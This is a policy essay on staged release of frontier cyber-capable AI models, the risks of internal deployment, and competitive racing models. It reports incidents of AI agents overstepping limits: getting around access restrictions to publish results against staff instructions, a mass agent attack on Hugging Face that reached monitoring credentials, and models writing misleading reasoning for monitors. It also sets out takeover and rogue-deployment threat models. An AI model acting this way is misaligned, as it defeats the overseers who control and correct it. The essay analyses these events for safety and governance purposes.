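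About three weeks before releasing GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, OpenAI ran it on the Linux kernel. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training in finding and exploiting flaws. One group of agents picked out the 7% of the kernel's 40 million lines that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. In another 30 hours, agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated virtual machines. The agents then wrote exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, which means complete control of the computer. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws that its agents could exploit this way, at about $1,280 each.

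An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had managed 166 with the same research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Defenders therefore have more to fix when a stronger model arrives, even where the work seemed finished, and they have to meet the head-start condition again for each generation.

Press accounts disagree about what happened to the 948 flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched them all. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* makes a similar claim in its headline, but its text says that maintainers had patched only 61. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* claims only that its system validated the flaws and generated patches for them, which are proposals until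 the maintainers accept them.

Help Net Security reports the status after ten days, when OpenAI had finished its scan and manual analysis, and Shao reports how many of the findings were new.

| Status of the flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Already patched in the main Linux code | 61 |
| Already under public discussion | 299 |
| Previously unknown, by OpenAI's count | 588 |

The three numbers add up to 948, so OpenAI probably got 588 by subtracting the other two from the total. (It also counts 43 flaws with patches in preparation, which must then overlap with the other groups.) This suggests that other people had independently found the remaining 360 flaws, or 38% of the total, and that the 61 patches did not result from OpenAI's work.

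By the time OpenAI released the model, it had reported 304 critical flaws to the maintainers with proposed patches, according to The Indian Express. Even if all 304 were new, another 284 new flaws were still unreported. OpenAI was sending the most serious first, as the Linux community had suggested, and its staff reviewed every exploit and patch beforehand. They had reason to check, because in an early run, 20 of the 200 exploits that the agents counted as successes had reached root through a different flaw.

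The 360 flaws that others had found suggest that a head start may not be exclusive. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports a similar pattern with OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Its developers told users that AI tools had several times identified a flaw that a different researcher later found independently. The developers now plan to publish fixes more often instead of saving them up. If honest researchers find the same flaws, attackers may find them too, and attackers have no reason to report them.

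Mozilla kept up with the flaws OpenAI found in Firefox much better than the maintainers in Anthropic's ledger kept up with theirs, although reports differ on how many it fixed. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high-severity, even though Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of leading models. It also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81. Stegmüller's *GPT-6 Cyber* puts the number fixed at more than 60, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* treats them all as patched.

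Google did something similar with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September. The Standard reports that Google gave the model first to vetted security experts and the US government. Early testers found a flaw in widely used hospital software that exposed personal information and that other advanced models had missed. Vetted defenders can also use Argon without its restrictions on hacking, through a programme called Fairwind.

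### Where the time goes

Finding flaws is now the shortest step. OpenAI's agents searched the relevant parts of the Linux kernel in half a day. Checking the results takes longer, although AI helps here too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early experiments produced too many false alarms to be practical. This changed with software that lets a model write and run its own test cases and discard suspected flaws it can't reproduce.

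People still have to check much of what is left. By October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and called its shortage of human reviewers the bottleneck. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

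If the finder skips the checking, the maintainers have to do it. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. It has also built a scanner that lets maintainers search their own code and sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He examined 34, found that 19 weren't security flaws, and confirmed six as low-severity. Curl is a single, unusually well-tested project, so other maintainers may get better results, but every false report takes time away from repairs.

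In Anthropic's ledger, the biggest delay comes after reporting, while maintainers prepare a fix. Maintainers fixed 217 flaws in the 209 days after the launch, or about one a day. They would need to fix 23 a day to clear the 4,866 waiting flaws by June 2027, the latest date in Anthropic's estimate, and more than 160 a day to clear them by December 2026.

Organisations with many engineers can fix flaws much faster. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Linux may also be catching up. According to ITPro, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, though he added that this "sounds lovely if true".

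Installing the patches is harder to speed up because it depends on many separate owners. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed a serious flaw. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked installation across 87,865 websites that did not yet show the fix the next day.

| Who updates PHP | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
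|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the flaw as used in attacks five days after the fix. Most of the owners who had to act for themselves were therefore still exposed when attacks began. Some may have had a fix that IPinfo couldn't see, because certain Linux distributions repair PHP without changing its version number, though IPinfo tried to exclude these cases. Higgins reports in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that OpenAI researchers found a serious PHP flaw that same month, probably this one. If so, their discovery led to a patch that many people didn't install in time.

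Companies are also slow to replace faulty parts inside their own programs. ZeroUno's *Sicurezza open source* cites two industry figures from a Red Hat report. Organisations take 54.8 days on average to resolve critical or high-impact flaws. For flaws in components that a company takes from someone else, the half-life is 358 days, meaning that companies have fixed half of them after that time. If they fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, the share fixed after *t* days is

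$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/358}$$

| Head start | Share of flawed components fixed |
|---|---|
| 58 days (Mythos Preview's lead in AISI's test) | 11% |
| 105 days (first internal use to Fable 5's release) | 18% |
| 6 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 51% |

These shares are optimistic in that they leave no time for finding and reporting the flaws. The average of 54.8 days fits within a 58-day head start but would leave about three days for everything else.

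Defenders don't need to fix every flaw. Roughly 95,000 flaws received an official identifier in 2026, and only around 200 of them were on CISA's list of flaws known to be used in attacks. Good triage could therefore remove much of the danger with a small share of the work. But the list covers only past attacks, made when exploits were expensive. OpenAI estimates that a comparable Linux exploit has earned researchers $20,000 to $70,000 in hacking contests. At $1,280 each, attackers could afford to use flaws that they used to ignore. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers had already seen the number of exploited flaws rise along with disclosures in 2026.

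The bottleneck is the work after discovery. For open-source software, it is mainly the time of reviewers and maintainers. For software that users update themselves, it is installing the patches. A developer can prepare for both before it has a new model by paying reviewers and maintainers, agreeing with them on a format for reports, and helping owners set up automatic updates. The model can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners already use it to do so.

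### Defenders without access

A head start for selected defenders leaves out everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models because their requests resemble an attacker's. According to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites, some security researchers say that even Daybreak's Blue tier is too limited and leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Garrity argues that Glasswing is shifting the work of sorting reports onto maintainers, the people it promised to help.

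Anthropic accepts part of the complaint. It wrote in June, when Glasswing had about 200 partners, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It explained that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Fable 5 came out a week later, with classifiers. In October Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access, which includes its most capable models.

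As part of its reply, OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme that will subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with few resources, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company was using a significant amount of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free.

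These replies are strongest for widely used software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates is safer, even if they have never heard of Glasswing, so it makes sense to give the best tools first to the people who maintain such software. The replies are weaker for a small company that has its own code or has set up its servers badly, because nobody else can repair those systems. Releasing a model sooner would help such a company, but it would also help attackers, and a new model can find flaws faster than small companies usually patch them.

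### Biological defence

Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind are all software security programmes, and their published results do not cover biological defence. Anthropic expects more capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, and biology is an obvious area where they could appear. A developer whose model could help design a pathogen might want scientists to use it first to develop vaccines, treatments or tests.

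The same condition would apply, but the later steps would take much longer. Mozilla can send a patch to millions of browsers at once, while a new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people. An interval of 105 days would cover little of that, but it could be long enough for work that ends in software or a procedure, such as improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

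## Risks of using a model inside the company first

A company that uses a new model for alignment research, hardening or defensive preparation starts running it before anyone outside can examine it. At that point the company itself knows little about how the model behaves.

### How a model can do harm before release

In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the habit of concentrating safety tests on the moment before release. The habit comes from ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it, while it is still inside the company, and METR listed three ways this could happen:

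- Somebody could steal the weights and use the model to do harm.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to computers that the company does not control, or win over human supporters by persuasion or threats.

A model could begin to misbehave while the company is still training it. Theft is the hardest risk to end, because even if the company stops its staff from using the model, somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist.

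METR still considered testing before release necessary, since it can prevent a lot of misuse by outsiders. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely. It also asked them to secure the weights, monitor internal use, publish their rules for unreleased models and protect whistleblowers. It accepted that openness raises the risk of theft, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of.

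A year later METR examined the danger from the models themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust against security measures. It expected that agents would be able to make one substantially more robust within months.

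The companies could withdraw without anyone finding out, and they could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, to protect its working relationships. Its conclusions may therefore be milder than those of a fully independent inquiry. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Such behaviour therefore occurs, but its frequency can't be worked out from the list because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

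Outsiders learn little about a company's internal use of a model unless the company discloses it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues add in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that rules designed for public release may not address the resulting risks.

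### What safety work adds to the risk

A model that drafts emails for staff can do only limited damage. Safety work requires much more access.

| Safety work | Access the model needs | What a misaligned model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faults in another model | Training data and training runs | Pass on its own faults |
| Reviewing transcripts for misbehaviour | Records of other models and the rules for flagging them | Excuse some cases and learn how to avoid being flagged |
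| Attacking the company's own systems | A place on the network and permission to break in | Keep quiet about some of the holes |
| Improving the monitors | The code that watches the company's agents | Leave a gap that it could use later |

Using a model for safety work gives it access to code and training runs, as capabilities research does, and also to the methods the company uses to decide whether to trust it. According to the newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, internal agents already work with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure that will produce the next models.

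A model can weaken these checks without intending to. METR used AI to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the models doing the analysis resembled those that had carried out the attack and were often swayed by the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has patched them. An agent assigned to improve such a system might find its weaknesses before the staff did.

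A company can give the sensitive jobs to an older model that it knows better and use the new one for research with scores that people can check, but it then loses much of the speed-up that made early access valuable. By contrast, Anthropic's 14-day rule lets a new model do alignment and security work before capabilities research, so the model's first jobs could be the ones that need the most sensitive access, when Anthropic has the least experience with it.

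### A pause that worked

In 2026 OpenAI built a general-purpose model that could work unsupervised for very long periods and that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company began limited, monitored internal use of the model.

The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one evaluation, staff told it to post its results only in the company's chat system, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then published them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the benchmark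 had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Even limited internal use can have effects that the company can't reverse.

Short tests are bad at finding rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful at random, on average once in 1,000 hours of work. A hundred one-hour tests would miss the fault about 90% of the time. If ten employees each ran the model nonstop for a week, there would be about an 81% chance of seeing it at least once. A real model may be worse, because it can take bigger risks the longer it stays stuck.

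OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, so the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its user would never have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

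To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed case was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computers for no good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. The rerun could show only that OpenAI had dealt with faults it already knew about, so OpenAI needed continued monitoring to find the rest.

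This is the strongest documented case for learning from limited internal use. The model's faults appeared while only a small group was using it, OpenAI could stop the model, and the failures led to better tests.

### Warning signs that OpenAI missed

On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Most were copies of a research model that the company had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several missed chances to stop the agents.

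| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages, both without permission | The leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity crashed a shared service | Security staff repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed |
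| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and investigating |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after agents first got onto the internet. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

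The agents were trying to do well on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring also required proof of how they had found it, and those who continued the attack for this reason gained nothing from it.

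In a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for ways around their tools and their isolation, and some were rewarded when they succeeded. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the test. The model's behaviour still varied a great deal. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join, so someone who watched only a few could have concluded that the model was safe.

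Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to find out how far the models could go. When OpenAI later tested the model with the software and instructions it uses in its public product, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimated in hindsight that its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on these evaluations. According to The Indian Express, outside investigators could examine only the week of the attack, so the account of the earlier signs comes mainly from OpenAI.

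The case weakens the assumption that a model is safer inside a company than outside it, because OpenAI's customers had better protection than its own test systems did. Anthropic's intrusions, which also happened during tests without the usual safeguards, are further evidence against this assumption. The case also shows that a company learns from internal use only if the people who notice a fault can get somebody to act on it.

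OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the main model involved. It requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, so a response that takes days is of little use.

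### Why a check at release may come too late

If much of the danger arises inside the company, holding a model back from the public does little about it. *Beware delaying public deployment* turns this into a step-by-step argument about AI takeover:

1. A company uses a model internally that can do AI research on its own, and the model builds a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does.
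3. Otherwise the company uses the successor internally to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

The takeover happens after a public release, but the goals behind it come from the model that did the research inside the company. According to the post, a check just before release probably would not stop the dangerous successor, because a model able to take over could also behave well in tests and influence the decision about its own release. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model. The successor might also escape or be stolen before release.

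The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project. In late 2027, a misaligned model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, and by December company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Humanity does not die until 2030, but a safety check then would be useless because people had already lost control in 2027. The post concludes that a company should delay release only if it also slows development and internal use.

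The post's argument depends on successors taking their goals from the model that builds them, which it mostly assumes. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning, and people chose how to train the next model. This limits how much a faulty model could pass on its goals. The assumption becomes more plausible as AI does more of the work with less supervision.

Using a new model to align the next one raises the same concern about inheritance as using it to make the next one smarter. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, for instance, it directly shaped another model's behaviour, as step 1 describes.

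According to the post, a model needs more ability to take over from inside the company than after release. If so, keeping a model of a given ability private adds some safety, though less than slowing its internal use would. One reader of the post disagreed and thought that a takeover by a model still inside the company was a much greater risk than a takeover after release.

### What early release would cost

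According to the post, delaying a model's public release probably helps against misuse for weeks or months. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because public use shows people what a model can do and lets more of them defend against it. In the long run, delay is probably harmful. Hacking and biology may need different treatment, according to the same post. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology, but a model can also refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering as many defenders.

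A company could also delay the release of every model long enough to keep defenders permanently ahead of attackers. According to the post, this may be the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term, but it is costly and requires discipline. If a much stronger model then reached the public all at once, society would be less prepared than if it had seen a series of smaller improvements.

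According to the post, the biggest downside of early release is plausibly that it helps rivals, which brings dangerous AI closer and shortens the leader's lead. The post suggests blocking requests for help with building frontier models, as Fable 5's classifiers do.

This remedy removes part of the benefit hoped for in the post. If the public version can't do frontier AI research, people outside the company can't see how good the internal version is at it, and the whole argument depends on that ability. Kirgis and colleagues ran into this problem when they could not test Fable 5 as a researcher.

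The post also warns that laws that apply mainly at release could lead companies to release models later while using them internally just as early. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. Making companies liable for harm could have a similar effect, since a model used only inside the company usually causes no direct harm that anyone could sue over. The post presents it as far from certain that such laws do more harm than good, and notes that delaying release could be a first step towards delaying internal use.

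### Releasing a model before using it for research

Since the AI Futures post, others have also proposed that companies release a model before using it for AI research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. Amodei suggested a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add a requirement that the model be public for at least 90 days before it does such work.

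Patel's version of the rule could leave room for safety work. For 90 days, the company could harden its systems and study the model's alignment while millions of people looked for faults in the model. But using the model to train a safer successor would break the rule unless the rule had an exception for alignment work, which is where a faulty model could do the most damage.

The rule would have to bind every leading company. If a company with a 58-day lead adopted it alone, a rival could catch up before the 90 days were over. Enforcement would also be difficult. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* discusses the related idea of making companies sell access to their internal models. It notes that companies might serve a weakened version or charge absurd prices, but describes these problems as solvable.

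Neither proposal would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It happened during a test, and companies have to test models before releasing them. A rule about AI research would not have applied to the evaluation, and one about public release would not have covered the model because OpenAI never planned to release it. Preventing such an attack takes the measures METR asked for in 2025, such as monitoring and security that start during training.

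### The case for starting inside

In its July account of the long-running model, OpenAI argues that tests never perfectly match real use, so a company should start with limited use that it can monitor and stop. This is also a reason not to release a model to the public first. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions. If 1,000 employees each run ten sessions a day, they will encounter it about once every ten days. If ten million members of the public each run one session, they will encounter it about 100 times on the first day. Internal use therefore finds the fault more slowly but with a small fraction of the harm, as long as the company is watching when it happens.

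Employees would take years to encounter a fault that appears once in 100 million sessions, and their work differs from what the public does with a model. They also can't easily catch a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being watched. More important for safety work, the number of sessions is a poor measure of the stakes, because a model with control over a training run can do more damage in one session than in thousands of conversations about recipes.

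The AI Futures post recommends that a model work first in lower-stakes settings, but these don't have to be public. A company could start a new model on ordinary office tasks with few permissions, then give it research tasks whose scores people can check, and only later give it access to training runs and monitors. This would use up some of the time before release, and a dangerous model might behave well until it got the access it needed to do harm. But the company would avoid giving the model the most power when it knows least about the model.

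Outside researchers could look for faults during the same period. *Model access for third parties* expects public models to lag three to six months behind internal ones and argues that outside safety researchers should get the same access as staff. The AI Futures post rejects limited release as a substitute for full release, but a few hundred specialists might find many of the faults the public would, with less risk of misuse.

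### Keeping models inside for good

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether to release the next models to the public at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem. Others would keep future models for internal use only, or stop training new ones.

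The sources said that the models had looked difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not say how many employees hold each view. Still, the sources' accounts fit the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic have made public.

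If the description is accurate, it is a poor argument for keeping the models inside the company. A company that can't contain a model in a test has little reason to trust it with its code. Keeping the model private would prevent misuse by outsiders, but not the three dangers that METR listed in 2025. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that researchers have also warned of risks from internal testing and use.

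Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model as well as what it releases. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Another option in the report is for companies to keep the full models for internal use and sell outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. That would bring in revenue and reduce misuse, but it would leave the strongest abilities with a few companies.

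Six days after the report, Anthropic announced delays to its internal work as well as its releases, as the AI Futures post recommends. But if pretraining starts in January and the release pause continues, the gap between its internal and public models could widen again.

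## Competitive pressure on the time before release

A company that delays the release of a finished model loses sales. It also has a reason to use the model to build the next one, since rivals are doing the same with theirs, and the delay does not reduce this pressure.

### What a delay costs in sales

In August 2026 a source told Reuters that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. A six-week delay costs much less than that, because customers keep paying for existing models and the company loses only the sales the new model would have added. If the new model raised sales by 20% from its first day, the delay would cost $1.5 billion.

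The loss grows if customers move to a rival and stay there. Losing 3% of sales for a year would cost about $2 billion more. Both percentages are invented, and outsiders can't see the real ones. Anthropic could probably bear losses of this size. It raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

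Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. According to techtrenches.dev, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close.

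Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The training delay postpones a model that was not due to go on sale for months, so any lost sales will also come later.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A company that delays only the release can continue its research at full speed, so he may have meant the lead that customers could see. GPT-5.5 was on sale for 47 days before Fable 5 appeared, so for most customers OpenAI was ahead during that time, whatever Anthropic had in private.

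### The pressure to build the next model

This pressure is growing because AI now does more of the research. In June 2026, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. By November, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the increase came from AI's help.

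Anthropic's index shows a similar change. The company reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may overstate Claude's contribution.

A company that keeps a new model away from its researchers gives up the extra speed. Let *v*₁ be the speed of research with its existing models and *v*₂ the speed with the new one. A wait of *d* days then sets the research back by

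$$d\left(1 - \frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

If research is 2 times as fast with existing models as without AI, and would be 2.5 times as fast with the new one, Anthropic's 14-day wait sets research back by 2.8 days. A 90-day wait, the longest initial period that Amodei wants Congress to require, would set it back by 18 days.

These losses recur with every new frontier model, and each one also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it applied to every improved model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He describes both figures as very uncertain. A company that adopts the rule alone loses time relative to its rivals with every new model.

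Racing also leaves less time for safety work with each model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that a company that develops models twice as fast replaces each one twice as quickly, so a model that would have been its best for four months is its best for only two. The company therefore finishes less safety research at each level of ability and reaches the next level less prepared. The next model may do safety research faster, but it also needs better safety measures than the one before.

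### The racing model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a leader can maintain and still win a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each competing team has a capability *c*, which measures how quickly it could finish without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of avoiding disaster.

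A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and its payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to cut its own safety as long as

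$$(1-e)s \geq s - \Delta$$

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by cutting its safety.

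More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With an enmity of 1, the leader's average safety is 33% with two teams and 17% with five.

In this model, a team wins by building the AI first and customers play no part, so keeping a product off the market gives the leader no extra room for safety. The model describes the pressure to build the next system, so it applies equally to a company that has stopped releasing AI models.

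### How long leads last

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the mean was about the same (28 months divided by 17), so very long leads must have been rare.

Seven weeks is less than the two months at the bottom of the range that Plan C assumes, and less than half of the 105-day interval in the Mythos case. A six-week delay would use up most of those seven weeks. Amodei gives a somewhat longer estimate, writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

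Time at the top can overstate or understate a company's competitive lead. The lead may be shorter than seven weeks because a rival has a comparable model before it has a better one. It may also be longer, because the count can include only models with known scores, and the company may have a stronger private model.

To compare these leads with the racing model, suppose that doing all the necessary safety work would slow a company by six months. The margin Δ is then the lead divided by six months.

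| Lead | Leader's safety if *e* = 1 | Leader's safety if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (Epoch AI's median) | 27% | 54% |
| 58 days (Mythos Preview in AISI's test) | 32% | 64% |
| 4.5 months (from Epoch AI's hacking index) | 75% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, a company needs a lead of three to six months to do all the safety work, and the usual lead is about a quarter to a half of that. The six months is only an illustration, so these fractions are not forecasts. If safety work took two years, even the longest of these leads would cover less than half of it.

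### Whether companies have to race

The formula depends only on the size of the lead and the enmity between teams, so a change in either can ease the pressure. Safety could also slow teams down less. If each unit of safety slows a team by *k* instead of 1, the same reasoning gives a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). In the earlier example, halving this slowdown raises the leader's safety from 50% to 100%.

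Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory implies that *k* is lower than it looks. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. AI-assisted alignment research could also lower *k* by speeding up safety work.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a company influences others most when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can race on safety, and is drawing others into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current safety practice is far from good enough. He adds that a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei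 concedes.

Making safety work easier may not be enough to prevent a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Danger grows as the more advanced company moves further above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. Sometimes the companies can sustain a pattern in which, when neither is ahead, they pause near the threshold and race only if they are already far above it. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all make this pattern easier to sustain.

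At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A race is possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can develop. A company with excellent automated safety researchers could therefore still race because it expects its rival to.

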